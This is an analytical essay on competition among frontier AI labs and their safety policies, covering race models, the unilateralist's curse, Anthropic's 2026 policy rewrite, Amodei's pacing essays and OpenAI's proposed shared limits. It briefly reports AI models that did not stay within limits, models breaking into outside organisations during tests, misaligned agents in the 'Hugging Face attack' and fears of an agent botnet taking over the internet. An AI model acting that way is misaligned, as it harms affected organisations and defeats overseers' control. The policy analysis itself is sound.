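OpenAI shelved Astra's successor because of how it tended to behave, whereas a capability-gated policy restricts a model based on what it can do. Astra itself had already crossed the highest cyber threshold. A lab can release a very capable model if it has good reason to trust both the model and its safeguards, but a model that does not stay within its limits gives the lab less reason to trust either.

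The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a planned launch when its tests go badly, even with a lot of money at stake. It protects customers and others a released model might harm. It does less to contain the model, because any further research on it means running it. OpenAI bears the commercial cost alone unless its rivals hold back too, and in November the company proposed limits that labs would share.

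## Deciding when rivals are close to the same threshold

A lab that shelves a model or delays a training run doesn't stop anyone else from training a similar model. When a rival is close to the same threshold, people often add to Vaniver's claim a second one, that somebody will cross the threshold anyway, so it is better for a careful lab to cross it first.

Vaniver compared the same crossing at two labs. The second claim is instead a comparison of two futures, one in which the careful lab crosses the threshold first and its rivals follow, and one in which it holds off and a rival crosses first.

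The second claim has four premises:

- the crossing is inevitable;
- the lab really is safer than its rivals;
- being first gives the lab time or influence that it can use to reduce the risk from others;
- the lab's lead does not make the others go faster.

### Why being safer is not enough

Suppose crossing the threshold carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at the careful lab and a 1% chance at its rival, the same invented figures as in the earlier comparison. If the careful lab crosses first, the rival still crosses a few months later, and the world faces both risks.

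| What happens | Risk from the careful lab | Risk from the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful lab holds off and the rival crosses | None | 1% | 1% |
| The careful lab crosses first and the rival follows, unchanged | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| The careful lab crosses first and the rival copies some of its safeguards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| The careful lab crosses first and the rival cuts corners to catch up | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
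| The careful lab holds off and the rival has only a 50% chance of crossing | None | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With these numbers, crossing first helps only if it cuts the rival's risk from 1% to below 0.9%. Even a lab with perfect safeguards would not make the world safer by going first unless it changed what the rival did. The case for going first therefore depends mostly on the last two premises, about influence and speed.

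### How well the premises hold up

A single lab probably can't prevent a crossing. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a lab that holds off alone would delay the world's first crossing by a few months. That delay may still be useful, since the safeguard upgrade in the invented timeline took four months. This doesn't show that governments couldn't prevent one.

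Any lab can believe that it is the careful one, but nobody has shown that any frontier lab is ten times safer than another. Anthropic has some evidence of its care, such as its uplift trial and the highest grade in Stelling and colleagues' comparison, although that grade was only about a third of the possible score. But its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges incidents at Anthropic that were similar to the Hugging Face attack but less severe. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that he blamed them partly on imperfect filtering of broken training environments.

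The case for influence is better. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies compete on safety. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few messages, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic's 2023 policy is another example, since GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks.

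However, Anthropic gained that influence by publishing a policy while its model was at ASL-2, not by crossing a threshold first. Amodei writes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. A careful lab could therefore keep much of its influence by staying near the frontier, without being the first to cross a threshold.

The premise about speed is the weakest, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, and that this leads others to race on both safety and capability. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate.

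Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In one case, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models how competition affects safety when several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

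A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, while at *e* = 1 it sees a rival's safe win as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning would be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The second team therefore prefers to overtake whenever:

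*s* > Δ ÷ *e*

The leader would risk losing if it were any safer than that. If Δ ÷ *e* is 1 or more, it can be completely safe and still win.

| Leader's gap (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | None |

The most capable team wins in every row, but it can be careful only if it has a big lead or the teams don't much mind losing to each other. Extra teams can raise the chance of disaster because they shrink the top team's lead. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the average chance is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

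Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can also increase the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Under the same assumptions, if two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. When they know both teams' capabilities, the chance averages 67%.

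These percentages are not forecasts for real labs. The model covers a single race with one winner, and the teams cannot make agreements or adopt each other's safeguards. All the teams also dislike disaster equally. But the model shows why even a well-intentioned lab may cut back on safety in a close race.

### Why separate judgments lead to too much action

In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed that a group can act too often even if its members aren't competing and all want what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the value of a step, with some error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. Because only one member needs to act, whether the step is taken depends on the most optimistic estimate.

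For example, if a step is unsafe and five labs each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten labs, it is about 65%. To bring the chance that at least one of five labs proceeds back down to 10%, each lab would have to reduce its error rate to about 2.1%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can discuss the evidence together, treat others' restraint as a sign that their own estimate is too optimistic, or let the group decide. If three of the five labs had to approve the step, they would wrongly go ahead only about 0.9% of the time. But a majority can also block a safe step.

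Labs use similar tests and read the same research, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If five labs each had a 10% error rate and always made identical mistakes, the chance that at least one of them proceeds would be 10%. If their mistakes were independent, it would be 41%. The true figure is probably between the two.

The curse also helps explain why a crossing can seem inevitable. If five labs face seven unsafe steps in a row, and each lab has an independent 10% chance of wrongly taking each step, the chance that at least one lab takes an unsafe step is about 97.5%. The chance is this high because each lab decides alone. A lab that goes ahead because "someone will cross anyway" is using another lab's likely mistake as a reason to take the same step.

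### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic made its rivals central to its safety policy in version 3.0. Its old policy had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable no matter what other developers did. In the new version, Anthropic argued that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

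Anthropic argued only that it should not fall far behind, which is easier to defend than the claim that a careful lab should be first. But the argument still depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals and on its research doing more good than its added competition does harm.

Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

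| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, by using the model or stealing it |
| Helping well-resourced teams make novel weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | The same kind of argument for stronger attackers, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
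| Automated research | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, alignment assessments and outside review | A strong argument that holds even for teams backed by top-tier states and for malicious insiders with the most access |

RAND's Level 4 is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had committed to reaching comparable security in the future, but now only recommends it. GovAI points out that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and might have lowered them if its competitors did not keep up. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

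If Anthropic defends a decision partly on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its policy requires its Risk Report to compare their capabilities and safeguards with its own. The report must also explain the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

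### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful, or far behind

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Scenario | Evidence required | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
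| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or will soon, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

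A "highly capable" model originally meant one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic has since revised the definition but still ties it to the threshold for automated research. It declared that threshold met in November 2026, so whether it has to delay under the first two commitments now seems to depend mainly on its rivals.

Neither commitment is likely to apply at the moment. When the leading companies are only months apart, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a similar model. The second commitment no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

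In the race model, the leader is under the most pressure to cut corners when several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, which may be realistic but makes its policy weakest there.

Anthropic softened this slightly in April 2026, when it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. The company described the change as mostly a clarification, and the passage remains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The passage doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything, but it suggests the company has not ruled out pausing alone.

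### How the rules about rivals loosened

Anthropic's 2023 policy left other companies' language models out of its baseline, so a rival's dangerous release could not lower the standard for Anthropic's next model. GovAI notes that even this policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence. The second version, from 2024, had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

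OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. But it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

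The public announcement is the best part of this clause because OpenAI has to admit that it is lowering its standard, and outsiders can then object. Anthropic's current policy starts from a lower standard, so it may never require such an announcement, although its Risk Reports should explain much of the same reasoning.

The comparison with the other developer is the weak part, because a lab only slightly safer than the least careful one could still be very dangerous. Small increases in risk also add up. If five labs each decide that another 0.2 percentage points is not meaningful, together they add one percentage point.

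### The incentive not to declare a crossing

Anthropic's case for the rewrite was only partly about rivals. According to GovAI, the company also argued that its old policy had created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause. This fits Karnofsky's account of feeling pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities.

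A lab that pauses for three months could lose its lead if a rival is two months behind, but would stay well ahead if the nearest rival is two years behind. The lab is therefore most tempted to read an ambiguous test result as a pass when an honest reading would mean losing the lead.

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for automated research. Dropping the penalty may have made the company more candid, but there are other possible explanations. METR had just judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and misleading investors carries legal risk. We can't tell from a single case which reason mattered most.

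Candour also has a drawback, because declaring a crossing does little to protect anyone if the lab gives up almost nothing by doing so. GovAI thinks a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led others to act. A lab that reports an unacceptably high risk but still defends releasing the model will not have the same effect.

Regulators could have an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, so that a lab could not avoid the consequences by interpreting its own test results generously. Anthropic supports a version of this. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

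### Karnofsky's defence and the broken promise

Karnofsky defended the rewrite, arguing that one lab pausing alone would achieve little and that nobody could specify in advance when doing so would be justified. GovAI reports that he also thought sufficient regulation was unlikely and that RAND's highest level of security was not yet possible. If he is right, Anthropic would eventually have had to break the old policy or pause for a very long time.

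GovAI describes three options for a company in this position:

- keep the promise and actually pause, which might mean falling behind;
- keep the promise but use the exception for careless rivals, which rewards the company for arguing that its own added risk is small;
- drop the promise, explain why and add other measures.

GovAI prefers the third option, and its researchers came to view the rewrite more favorably as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it was better for the company to be honest about this than to make a promise it would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguards already in place.

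GovAI nevertheless agrees with Karnofsky that Anthropic gave people the impression that the old policy was binding, and adds that the company failed to correct it. The damage extends beyond Anthropic, because outsiders who are asked to accept that a careful lab should cross first need some assurance that the lab will stay careful when that requires sacrifices.

GovAI also worried that companies that had copied Anthropic's framework might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding its new reports. Anthropic would then be leading a race to the bottom, the opposite of what it wants. GovAI also thought that if the main problem is collective action, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation in early 2026.

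### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei took up that campaign on 12 September. In the first of his two essays, he wrote that labs must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

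He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. Now they could learn a great deal from existing models, and he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning supports pausing late, but Amodei wants a slower pace rather than a halt.

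His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to verification.

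Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae objects that letting outsiders watch does not slow the company down, and that every step that would do so depends on someone else. Amodei acknowledged that the second step is legally difficult. According to Infobae, it would require the US government to exempt competitors from antitrust law before they could even discuss limits.

The objection is fair, but evaluators could still make the later steps easier. A lab will hesitate to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are keeping to the agreement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set voluntary standards while legislation is pending, and that permanent evaluators would make those standards easier to verify. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as agreeing that labs need to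 pace frontier AI development.

### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. WPXI reports that he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security improve correspondingly. Such a law would hold every frontier lab to something close to Anthropic's old conditional pause.

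Amodei also announced two steps that Anthropic was taking alone. One was the delay of at least six weeks in training its next frontier model, which he said the company would extend if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. A six-week delay uses up almost half of Anthropic's lead if its nearest rival is three months behind, but it is less than an eighth of the extra year that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk.

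The other step was a waiting period. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to improve future models' capabilities. According to techtrenches.dev, safety, security and alignment work is exempt, and Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier labs to wait 60 to 90 days.

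A rough calculation shows how much such a wait could slow a lab. Assume that a lab produces a new frontier model every 120 days (an invented figure) and can't start on the next one until it may use the latest:

| Waiting period | Time between models | Reduction in pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | None |
| 14 days | 134 days | 10% |
| 60 days | 180 days | 33% |
| 90 days | 210 days | 43% |

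These are upper limits, since the lab's people and older models keep working during the wait. At 14 days, the rule mainly tests whether a lab can separate capability research from safety research. That will be difficult, because a better method for finding a model's mistakes can serve both. The critic at techtrenches.dev points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as which.

The same critic doubts that outsiders can verify the longer delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and outsiders may not see when training starts. The critic adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors on 26 October, in a document where a false statement would carry legal risk. That disclosure is evidence that the delay is real, but also that the essay didn't prompt it. Embedded evaluators could check the dates if Anthropic lets them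 publish what they find.

The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors. WPXI reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. According to techtrenches.dev, index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. How much the delay hurts Anthropic will depend on what rivals do by January.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

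OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, in an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes two principles. The first is that the industry should limit how far AI may surpass people, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they cross each of a series of capability thresholds.

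The second principle is a capability-gated policy that every lab would share. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards allow progress without putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage". In the race model, a rival could then no longer overtake the leader by giving up safety, so the leader could take more precautions.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

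OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is when it predicts text, so a lower number is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but labs would have to test on the same text and make sure no model had trained on it. It also largely misses what a model gains from later training, better prompts and better tools. A threshold based mainly on perplexity would therefore have the same gap as the old schedule based on effective compute. A model could stay below the limit and still become much better at breaking into computers.

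OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to start because Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But OpenAI has not yet proposed a number for the threshold or a test that would show that the safeguards are sufficient.

The company also plans to publish its perplexity results over time. This would help the industry agree on a scale. But the race model suggests a danger in labs publishing how capable they are before they have agreed on any limits, because each would know exactly how close its rivals are and might cut corners in response. Sharing evidence about safeguards at the same time would reduce that danger.

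### The missing international agreement

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, objects that such measures are not enough without an international agreement. Amodei's figures support this objection. He wants an extra year or two, but says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American labs slowed down by a year or two, Chinese labs could catch up before the slowdown ended.

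Amodei proposes widening the US lead over China while using some of it to slow down. He supports export controls on advanced chips, better protection against the theft of models, and negotiations. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him about much else, agrees that the US has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This makes a slowdown of several months defensible without China's agreement, but one of two years would be much harder to sustain.

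Infobae reports that Amodei also imagines an international speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares it to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles during the Cold War, and considers it just at the edge of what is possible. Inspectors could count missile silos from satellites, whereas a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would not limit what either country trains.
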